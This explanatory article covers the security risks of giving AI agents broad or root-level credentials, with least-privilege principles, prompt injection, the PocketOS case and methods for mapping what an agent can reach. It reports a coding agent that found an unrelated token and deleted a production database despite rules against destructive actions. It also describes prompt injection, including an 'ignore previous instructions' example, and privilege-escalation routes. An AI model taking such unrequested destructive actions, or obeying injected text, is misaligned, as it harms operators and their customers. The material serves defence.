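# Root-Level Credentials for AI Models: How a Compromised Model Exposes Backend Systems, and How to Limit Its Access

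## Credentials, privileges and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model together with an ordinary program, called the harness, that lets the model act on other computer systems. The harness turns some of the model's text into calls to tools and feeds the results back to the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a person who has set a task in ordinary language. Those calls reach the backend, which includes databases, cloud accounts, internal services and code repositories.

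A backend normally requires a credential, a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request. Each credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. A root-level credential covers everything or close to it, so it passes all or nearly all of a system's permission checks. People who connect models to backends often give them root-level credentials so that no request fails for lack of permission. But anyone who takes control of the model gets the same access, whether that is an outside attacker or someone who tampered with the model or its surroundings. The model can also misuse its access by mistake, without anyone steering it. In all these cases the model is compromised, meaning that its actions no longer follow its operator's intention.

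### One request, from text to database

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with access to its order database, and an employee asks it for the status of order 4417. The model's input contains the question, the operator's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. One tool, `run_query`, takes a database query written in SQL. The model outputs structured text that names `run_query` and gives it the argument `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4417`.

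So far nothing has happened outside the model. The harness now parses the text, recognises the tool's name and sends the query to the database over a connection it opened earlier, using a username and password from its own configuration. The model was not involved in opening that connection. The database checks that the role that logged in may read `orders`, then returns a row. The harness adds the row to the model's input, and the model writes its answer.

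Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data through intermediary programs called MCP servers. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the model reads to learn what it can call. The MCP server may then hold the credential instead of the harness, but the database handles requests the same way.

If a model sends the statement `DELETE FROM orders`, the database checks whether the model's role may delete from that table. If it may, the database deletes every row. A member of staff may have asked for a clean-up, a customer's message may have contained the instruction, or the model may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. The check is the same in each case, because the database receives only the role and the statement, not the model's reasoning.

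*Row Security Policies*, a section of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, shows how a command's effect depends on the role that sends it. In its example, a table holds three users' records, and a role called `alice` sends a command that overwrites the password field without specifying which rows to change. The database changes only Alice's row. If a database administrator sent the same command, it would overwrite the password field in all three rows.

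### Kinds of credential, and four kinds of root

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), separate two acts that a login tends to blur. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant that identity access to certain information. A credential does the first, and the backend's stored permissions for that identity do the second. Agents commonly use these:

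- A password is a secret string that backs up a claimed identity. An agent's password often belongs to a database role that no human being logs in as.
- An API key is a long random string that a program sends with its requests to a web service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from programs.) It typically stands for a project or an account and works until someone revokes it.
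- An access token does a similar job, but a login step issues it, commonly with a stated scope and an expiry time.
- A service account is an identity, where the other three are secrets. It belongs to a program, which proves the identity with passwords, keys or tokens of its own.

A backend accepts most of these credentials from anyone who holds them, so it cannot distinguish the harness from a thief with a copy of the key, or a model doing its job from one that an attacker has misled.

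The term "root" comes from Unix, where it is the name of the administrator's account. The operating system does not apply ordinary file permissions to programs that run as root, so an agent that executes commands under that account can read every other program's configuration files on the machine, including any passwords in them. Some systems divide root's powers into separate privileges, but even one of these can be broad. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of CAP_CHOWN, a flag that lets its holder change the ownership of any file on the system.

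In a cloud account, the equivalent of root access is the owner's login, or an administrator role whose policy permits every action on every resource. Such a credential controls all the account's machines and storage, any backups kept in the same account, and the permission settings that might otherwise have restricted it.

Databases can also limit access themselves through row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows each role may read or change. In PostgreSQL, a table's owner turns it on and writes policies, such as one that lets managers access only the accounts whose `manager` field contains their name. The database checks each row against the policy before it applies the query's own conditions, except for functions guaranteed not to leak information, so rewording a query does not expose more rows. Row-level security does not cover commands that act on a whole table, such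 as `TRUNCATE`, which empties it; these require a separate permission. It also does not apply to superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute or, by default, the table's owner. An agent that logs in as the owner may therefore bypass every policy on the table, even if it was never designated an administrator.

According to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*, a superuser bypasses every permission check except the right to log in, and the manual advises people to do most of their work as another role. BYPASSRLS is narrower because it lifts only the row policies, but a role can have both BYPASSRLS and broad permissions. One widely used example is in Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. According to Supabase's *API keys*, its secret keys act through a built-in role, `service_role`, that has BYPASSRLS and full access to a project's data. An agent with that role was the target in a much-discussed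 demonstration attack. Even if a developer writes flawless row policies for the shop's customers, none of them apply to an agent that uses a secret key.

That key works for only one project, while an account-wide API token allows everything its owner can do across all projects and environments in a hosting account. The token's name and appearance may not reveal this. Unless the provider limits its scope, a token created for one small task can also delete a production database, as the company PocketOS discovered.

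### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder drew up eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, three of which apply directly to agents. They offered all eight as warnings. If a design violates one, its builders should carefully examine why, though the design is not necessarily broken.

Least privilege is the best-known design principle in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems." It holds that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the damage an accident or error can do. A less often remembered benefit is that investigators have fewer programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused, because fewer programs hold it. The paper gives the example of an airline clerk who may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but may not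 print the full passenger list. A police request for the list therefore has to go to a suitable level of management. An AI support agent with a root-level credential could print such a list without that review, and could also delete it.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A superuser connection bypasses most of these checks. Agents also make the source of a request harder to identify, even when their permissions are modest. The shop's database correctly identifies the support agent's role as the source of a query, but this doesn't show whether a sentence in a stranger's email led to the query.

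Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants access explicitly usually causes a refusal, which someone notices quickly. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let people in, and nobody may ever notice it in normal use. In PostgreSQL, for example, if row-level security is enabled on a table that has no policy, ordinary roles cannot see or change any rows. An agent whose credential is too narrow gets an error message on the first day, but one whose credential is too broad works normally, so the excess access may go unnoticed.

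### Hardy's compiler

A program with sensible permissions can still misuse them for somebody else. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the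 license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Nobody broke a password or exploited a bug in the operating system. Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reason to use them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL in particular, and then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code had been correct when its authors wrote it. It became wrong on the day the staff added the license, without a line of it changing. (Anyone about to add one more permission to a working agent might keep that in mind.)

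Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its license, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and accept another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for BILL could not have directed anything there. Hardy had an interest in this solution because his company made a capability-based operating system, but his diagnosis holds even if one rejects that solution.

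A confused deputy is a program tricked by a less privileged caller into using its authority on the caller's behalf. Miller and colleagues trace the problem in large part to ambient authority, which they define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A Unix program, for example, requests a file by name without presenting a particular credential, and the account it runs under determines whether the request succeeds.

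The shop's `run_query` tool works the same way. The model's tool call contains a statement to run but doesn't specify which privileges to run it with. The harness sends every statement over the same connection, whether the model is answering a staff member's request or following an instruction embedded in a customer's complaint.

The shop could give its agent two connections, one with the staff member's authority and one with the customer's. Separating authority this way would solve much of the problem for a compiler, because a programmer decides once, in code, which authority goes with which file. Even so, Miller and colleagues caution that a program that tries every credential until one works can be confused again. The problem is worse for an agent if the model picks the connection, because it bases that choice on text that the attacker may have written.

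### When the deputy is a language model

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no login, only a way to get text in front of the model, such as a support ticket or a web page.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The attack resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the program sends the command and the user's value to the database separately, and the database never treats the value as a command.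 A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes) and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark untrusted passages or filter for known attacks, and each of these may lower the attack's success rate. In David C's view, they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

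He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly suspect that provable defences may be impossible to build on a guard that sometimes fails. If the guard refuses improper access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it doesn't.

Christodorescu and colleagues also explain that no one can simply forbid models to take instructions from what they read, because users often want them to. Documentation for a tool is supposed to change how an agent behaves, and MCP tool descriptions are outside instructions by design. An agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, may find that the issue depends on another one and reasonably summarise both. An attack differs in where the new instruction came from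 and how far it moves the task. Web browsers face a related problem when pages load scripts from elsewhere, and they restrict which scripts may load and what data each may touch. It is much harder for an agent to establish where an instruction came from, and Christodorescu and colleagues find nothing as dependable as the browser's sandboxes to contain the instructions an agent follows.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can analyse the code to check that the list is accurate. With an agent, Christodorescu and colleagues write, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent in effect writes a new program each time. In their example, a user asks the agent to comment on GitLab issue 745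 that the work is done. For that task, the agent should be able only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out a new policy, which is safe but discards useful context. Or it could adjust the existing policy while the agent's input already contains text from strangers, but how to do that securely is still a research question.

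This applies most to general-purpose agents, the kind that drive a browser or write and run code. The harness is still a fixed program with a fixed list of tools, and a narrow list makes it easy to see the most an agent can do. If the shop's agent had a single tool that took an order number and returned a status, its owner could quickly work out that it needed only read access to two columns of one table. `run_query` accepts any SQL, so the only limit on what it can do is the scope of the credential it uses.

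## How models come to hold administrator access

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. The agent was doing routine work when it found and used a credential that gave far more access than the credential's owner knew. No attacker was involved, either through planted instructions or a stolen key.

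### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't explain. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (the disk storage that holds a database's files) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

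The agent needed a token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent attached the token to a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume that held the production data. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

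On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that on 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, apparently in full.

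When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. That may be right, but a model's explanation of an earlier action is text generated afterward, not a log entry. Railway confirms the request, the token and the result, none of which depend on the model's explanation. Crane adds that the agent had been given written rules against destructive actions nobody had asked for, but these rules did not limit what the API would accept.

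### Did narrower tokens exist?

Crane blamed Railway's permission system. He wrote that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root". Railway's documentation contradicts part of this. A January 2026 copy of its *Public API Reference* describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. By November 2025, Railway had documented separate settings in its command-line tool for a project token and a broader one.

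Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's reply to the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which lists four levels of access. In the table, a workspace is a group of projects, usually a team's, and OAuth is a standard that lets a user approve an outside application's access without giving it a password. The recommended uses come from a later edition of Railway's documentation, *Public API*.

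| Token | What it covers | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner may do, in every workspace the owner belongs to | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace | All resources in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project | One environment in one project | Deployments, automation for one service |
| OAuth | The permissions a user has approved | Outside applications acting for that user |

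PocketOS's token was an account token, which grants the broadest access of the four types. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required.

On Railway's page for account and workspace tokens, the user picks a workspace from a menu or selects "No workspace". Selecting "No workspace" produces a token for the whole account, though it looks like the smaller grant. One user of Railway's forum, jjao, called this "slightly unintuitive" in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*. When Railway (2026) introduced its OAuth login in January 2026, its announcement described customers making tokens by hand and hoping "they didn't mess up the permissions".

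The forum's advice could also push people towards the widest token. A customer named Weber wanted a program to manage scheduled jobs and monitor deployments. He made workspace tokens and tested them with a query called `me`, which returns the user's name and email address. The query failed because it works only with account tokens, and the reply told him to make one by selecting "No workspace". Railway says a workspace token has access to everything in its workspace, so his first tokens would probably have been enough for his program. The January documentation gave the `me` query as its first example.

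Crane was right about operations, however. The tokens that customers make in Railway's dashboard differ in which projects and environments they cover, and even the November 2026 documentation lists none that can only manage domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a project token for them would have had to cover production, and it could presumably have deleted the production volume too. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it might not have saved this database.

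### Were the backups gone?

Crane wrote that the backups disappeared with the volume because Railway stored them in it. Abdelwahab says instead that the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups for all customers, even those who haven't set up their own.

Railway's documentation supports Crane's reading of what a customer could count on. In February 2026, Railway listed as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The recovery supports Abdelwahab, since the data still existed somewhere, although he doesn't specify which copy Railway used. For about three days, PocketOS had no newer backup it could restore by itself and depended on Railway to find one.

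Railway has since given API deletions the 48-hour delay its dashboard already had, and added a delay for backups. But in August 2026 it was still warning customers that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself. It recommends logical dumps for that case, which are exported copies of the database's contents.

### How access outgrows the job

Railway's token page defaults to wide access, but a careful user could choose something narrower. Some services offer no such choice. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with a connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write all of it. Prisma has no way to limit the string to certain tables or to read-only access, so a developer who gives it to an agent for even a small task gives the agent access to the whole database.

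The credential often belongs to a person. Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes the PocketOS token as a long-lived, account-wide token on a developer's machine. Developers accumulate permissions over years of different work, and an agent that uses a developer's token gets all of them. Even if nobody gives it a login, an agent running under the developer's account on a laptop can read any file that account can read and use command-line tools that are still logged in. An agent can act under a person's login or have its own identity, and both designs have drawbacks.

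A company that gives its agent a separate identity can still give it too much access. The Hacker News published an article by Wing Security, which sells tools for monitoring agents, about agents that serve a whole department through one service account. Its example is a marketing agent with broad access to customer data in Databricks, a data-analysis platform. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks the agent why customers are leaving, and the answer includes details from customer records he couldn't have opened himself. The database checks the agent's permissions, not his, and the access log records the agent's name. This is Hardy's confused deputy, although nobody in the example acts maliciously. The example isn't attributed to a named company, but any account that can do what any of its users might ask needs all their permissions combined.

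An agent's access can also grow over time. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at JumpCloud, which sells access-management software, describes a common sequence. To show that an agent is useful, a team connects it through an existing service account or API key. The pilot works and moves into production with the original token still active. The agent then receives new permissions for new tasks, and nobody removes the old ones. When an employee leaves, a manager and a personnel process normally prompt someone to close the account. An agent may have neither, and it may keep permissions it inherited from a creator who has since changed jobs.

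Developers also leave secrets on disk, as Crane did, usually because a script once needed one. A forgotten token used to be dangerous mainly if someone broke into the machine. The risk is much greater when an agent works on the same machine, because it may come across the token while searching files for an ordinary task.

The people who set permissions often cannot predict what users will ask a general-purpose agent to do. According to The Hacker News article, companies respond by granting broad access in advance so that the agent can handle whatever users request.

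### How common is it?

Most of the figures come from companies that sell products meant to address the problem. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports an online survey commissioned by 1Password, which makes a password manager and sells access control for AI agents. The survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development or engineering.

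Among the developers, 40% said they give agents persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task ends. Respondents at 41% of organizations reported that agents reach data they have no approval to access. In a separate post, 1Password reports that 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access, based on a survey it dates to June 2026. Secrets were often easy to reach, with 30% of respondents keeping some in environment files, 26% in plain text in a remote code repository, and 25% directly in code, scripts or configuration files. Many of these people also use a proper secrets manager, and Atwell reports that 64% mix secure and insecure methods.

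The answers about habits are the most useful, because people were describing what they do themselves. Answers about a whole company are less reliable. A third of the IT and security staff did not know how many agents or other non-human identities their company used, and Atwell acknowledges that anyone can only make a best guess about what agents can access. About 27% reported a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities, rising to 33% among developers who use agents. But that category includes every service account and API key, so these figures do not show how many incidents agents caused.

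Teleport (2026), which sells identity systems for computing infrastructure, makes a stronger claim in the headline of a press release, that over-privileged AI systems "drive 4.5x higher incident rates". The number comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), for which Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025. Seventy percent said their AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same work, though most of those said only slightly more. Where AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% of organizations reported an incident, compared with 17% where access matched the task, a ratio of roughly 4.5.

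The survey's overall incident rate of 59% combines the 35% who had confirmed an AI-related incident with the 24% who suspected one but could not prove it. Teleport does not give the size of the two groups, but if all 205 organizations fell into one or the other, the overall rate implies that roughly 59 had well-fitted access and that about ten of those reported an incident. If three more organizations in that group had reported one, the ratio would have fallen from 4.5 to about 3.5.

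Small numbers alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap, but other differences between the groups might. A company that uses AI heavily will probably grant it more access and also have more occasions for something to go wrong. The share of organizations reporting incidents ranged from 36% in the lowest industry to 84% in financial services. It was also 72% among organizations confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest, though confidence itself probably doesn't cause incidents. Hindsight is also a problem, because a security chief who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to know, and to admit, that the system had too much access.

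The survey shows a correlation, since nobody reduced an agent's access and then counted the incidents that followed. Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, writes that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x", but these interviews cannot establish that. The argument for narrow credentials is stronger without that number and does not need a survey, because a token that lacks permission to delete a volume cannot be used to delete one.

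### What broad access gets right

People who grant broad access are usually trying to avoid real disruption, since every restriction is one more thing that can break, often while someone is waiting for the work. Atwell's respondents reported disruption from expired, revoked or otherwise faulty credentials more than any other trouble with non-human identities. 38% had experienced it, compared with 27% who reported an incident from excess privilege. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired and nobody knew the agent was using it.

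Narrow access also takes longer to set up. Somebody has to work out which operations the agent needs, check whether the provider has permissions that match them, and do this again when the job changes. This can take longer than the experiment itself, which may last only a week. If the agent works in a disposable project with no real data and no way to reach other systems, it is sensible to give it full control of that project.

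The argument is much weaker for production systems. Renewing an expired credential normally ends the outage it caused, but a deleted database may be lost permanently. Crane also made his token for a predictable job, adding and removing domains. Whoever set up the token got the convenience, while the rental firms suffered the consequences on Saturday morning. Jason Meller of 1Password argues in Atwell's post that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing", or people won't do it. His employer sells products meant to make security easier, but Railway's token menu is good evidence for his point.

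The PocketOS agent also shows that a narrow credential limits an agent only if the agent can't reach a broader one. When the login it was using in staging didn't work, it looked for another and found one.

### Listing every credential an agent holds or can find

An inventory therefore has to include the credentials an agent can find as well as those someone gave it. The following order starts with the credentials the agent certainly has.

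1. Log in to the machine or container where the harness runs, using the same operating-system account. If the agent can run commands or open files, it can read whatever this account can read. An agent with a few fixed tools can do less, but the credentials behind those tools still belong on the list.

2. Read the harness's configuration and that of every MCP server it starts. Look for passwords, API keys and database connection strings, and follow any reference to another file.

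3. List the environment variables of the running harness. These are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Railway's command-line tool, for instance, reads a project token from `RAILWAY_TOKEN` and a broader one from `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN`.

4. Search the files, and not only those in the project folder, since PocketOS's token was in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Check environment files, scripts, SSH keys (which open remote logins), old copies of projects and the saved logins of command-line tools. Search the full history of each code repository as well, because a secret that someone deleted last year is usually still in an earlier version.

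5. Search the logs. Pitts lists them alongside configuration files and code as places where AI tools expose secrets. Include the shell's command history, the output of automated builds and the agent's own saved conversations, which may contain a password that somebody pasted in to save time.

6. If the agent runs in a cloud, check the metadata service. This is an internal address from which a virtual machine can request information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the role its owner has assigned to it. Those credentials may appear in no file at all, so a search of the disk won't find them.

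7. Go through the connected tools one by one: MCP servers, browser sessions that are still logged in, chat and email accounts, code-hosting services. The agent may never see the secret behind a tool, but it can act with it. For each tool, find out which account the tool uses at the other end.

8. Look at what the hosting provider stores. Customers commonly keep database passwords, API keys and cloud credentials there as variables, and Railway's API can manage them, so a token for the host may lead to many others. These secrets can also leak without any action by the agent. In October 2026, in an attack unrelated to PocketOS, an intruder obtained and decrypted variables from as many as 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, about 100,000, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*. Railway invalidated every user session and token.

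An inventory of credentials should record where each one is, which account it belongs to, who made it and why, when it expires, and what it permits. It should leave out the secrets themselves, because anyone who stole the file could use them. ITPro's article recommends a named owner for every agent, and naming an owner for each credential helps too. If nobody can say what a token is for, someone should find out what still uses it before revoking it.

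The service that issued a credential is a better guide to its permissions than the credential's name or original purpose. Crane's token was meant for domains. Cooper and colleagues explain that the intruder at Railway began with a credential that Railway had intended only for completing builds, but another internal system accepted it and returned records of other customers' builds. If the issuer's page is unclear, a harmless read request can help. On Railway, the `me` query that misled Weber is a good test, because a token from the dashboard that returns a name and email address covers the whole account.

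## Working out what one compromised model could reach

To work out what a compromised agent could reach, whoever runs it has to trace each of its credentials through the systems that accept it. A list of credentials shows only where the agent can log in, not what it can do there or whether it would find anything that gives it further access. The agent's reach is everything that someone in control of it could read, change or destroy, directly or through further credentials. Security researchers often call this the blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, gives one common definition of the term as all the resources that a user or program can access in a graph of permissions.

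### Reach and single points of failure

People often describe an agent with a root-level credential as a single point of failure. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines this as the failure of an item that would make the whole system fail and that no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates for. The standard covers hardware and explicitly excludes software, but its definition works for an agent if we specify which failure we mean.

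An agent can fail by stopping or by acting against its operator's intention. If the shop's support agent stops, employees can answer tickets by hand, so the agent is not a single point of failure. But if an attacker takes control of the agent while it holds an administrator credential that also covers the backups, the attacker can delete the order database and every copy of it, leaving the shop with nothing to restore. Engineers usually protect against a component stopping by adding a spare, but a second agent with the same credential would increase the risk of an attack by giving an attacker another way in.

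A model's reach is the list of everything an attacker could do through it, and that list can be long even when the model isn't a single point of failure. If the shop moves its backups to an account the agent can't access, the agent can no longer put the shop out of business by deleting the database, but an attacker could still use it to copy every customer's record.

### Drawing the graph

Network administrators have worked out what an intruder could reach this way for years. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the idea to Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, who in 2009 described an "identity snowball attack" on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers. An intruder starts with one user's account, uses it to get into others, and keeps moving towards the most valuable machines. Tools such as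 BloodHound now map these paths automatically.

For an agent, the graph has a point for the agent itself, one for each credential and one for each system or store of data. Four kinds of arrow connect them:

- *Can read* covers data that the agent could copy.
- *Can change* includes deleting, and also adding data that another program will act on.
- *Can obtain a further credential* applies where the agent could find a secret, create one or take on another identity.
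- *Can alter permissions or logs* marks places where the agent could give itself more access or remove the evidence of what it did.

The analyst then builds the graph in rounds, starting with the agent and every credential in the inventory. In each round, the analyst draws an arrow for each action the agent's credentials permit, then checks whether any data the agent can now read contains further credentials, and whether any system it can now change runs under a more powerful identity. The analyst adds any new credentials and identities to those the agent already has, and repeats the process until a full round adds nothing and the graph is complete.

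Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, give an exact version of this procedure for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. If A(e) is the set of permissions that an identity e holds, each round replaces it with

A′(e) = A(e) ∪ A(e₁) ∪ A(e₂) ∪ …

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the identities whose permissions currently pass to e, such as a group it belongs to. Their program repeats this until no set grows. It then lets the attacker's identity use any permission it has gained to open a new route, and repeats the calculation.

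The worked example follows the 2019 breach at Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a virtual machine whose role, in this simplified version, could not read the stored data. It could only take on a second role, which could read the data. Someone who reviewed the machine's own permissions would have found no access to customer records.

A small business can draw its graph on paper, but larger organizations need software. The two real company configurations that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 204 identities and 1,854 permissions, and each contained a path of at least five steps. Software can also miss paths. Hu and colleagues compared four existing tools and concluded that none fully covered even one of the five ways they had found to gain permissions. They were promoting their own tool, but if a single scanner finds no path, that is still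 weak evidence that none exists.

### Root-level access under other names

A review of more than 14,000 AWS operations found five ways an identity can expand its access: attach a new policy to itself, get a cloud service to change its permissions, join a group, alter code that runs under another identity, or create a login for another identity. None of these requires a credential called "administrator", so three kinds of access count as root-level until someone shows otherwise.

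An agent that can read a secrets store, a service that keeps other programs' credentials, has the combined access of all the credentials in it. The permission that allows this may look minor. The manual for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, warns in *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* that permission to *list* secrets also reveals their contents.

A deployment pipeline automatically builds code and puts it into production. An agent that can change what the pipeline deploys can run its own code under the production system's identity, with access to any passwords available to that identity. Similarly, anyone who can start a program in one section of a Kubernetes cluster can run it under any service account in that section and give it access to the section's secrets.

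Permission settings are the most direct route, because an agent that can edit them can grant itself whatever it lacks.

A pipeline that publishes only a static website from an otherwise empty account is an exception, because it reaches only the website. But the person who drew the graph should be able to show this with more evidence than a label. In Kubernetes, for example, a `get` permission usually allows only reading, but on the `nodes/proxy` resource it lets the holder run commands in every program on a machine, and those commands bypass the audit log.

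Microsoft's documentation for the Agent ID Administrator role was also misleading. The role is for managing the identities of AI agents in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and was documented as covering only agent-related objects. According to Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, anyone with the role could become the owner of any application's identity, add a new secret to it and sign in as that application. Silverfort, which sells identity security, demonstrated this on an application that held Entra's Global Administrator role. Its researchers think the flaw arose because Microsoft had built agent identities from the same kind of object as other applications' identities. Until Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 9 April 2026, a graph drawn from the documentation would have missed the role's access to other applications.

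### Permissions that are harmless one by one

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an AWS toolkit for deploying agents on the AgentCore service. By default, the toolkit gave each agent a role that could read the memory of every other agent in the account, including its conversations with users. To read another agent's memory, an agent needed that memory's ID, which it would not normally have. But the role could also download any agent's container image, the package that contains its program, and Unit 42 found the memory ID in a file inside one. Together, these permissions let a compromised agent read or falsify other agents' memories. AWS told Unit 42 that nobody should use these automatically created roles in production, and added a warning to its documentation.

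An ordinary graph can miss a capability that requires two others together, because each arrow joins only two points. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they have, even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. The practical remedy is to add junctions to the graph, each reachable only when the agent has reached every point with an arrow into it, and to check them in each round.

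A well-known pair of AWS permissions is risky in combination. `iam:PassRole` lets its holder assign a role to a resource, and `ec2:RunInstances` lets its holder start a virtual machine. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) explains that someone with both might start a machine that has more access than they do. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* warns that permission to create AgentCore resources can be used in the same way.

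Some combinations of tool calls do damage without giving the agent any new permission. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each call passes its own check, but together they leak the document's contents. The graph should therefore mark every way that text can leave the system. The shop's support agent writes to customers, so it could send them anything it can read.

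The graph should also include other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) connects two agents if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. It treats every message channel as two-way, because the reply to a delegated task can carry a prompt injection. Parisel adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve somebody else's access, and a review of the agent's data permissions would miss that authority.

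A graph of every possible influence could connect most of a large company's agents, so Parisel keeps only the connections above a risk threshold that the company chooses. He notes that a path on the graph indicates exposure but does not prove that an attack would work. Reach in general is likewise an upper limit, and a real attacker may get much less.

### The shop's support agent

The shop and its figures are invented. Its support agent reads tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds. The database has 40 tables and holds records on 200,000 customers. One table contains the secret key that the shop uses to send instructions to its payment company. The backups are in the same hosting account as the database.

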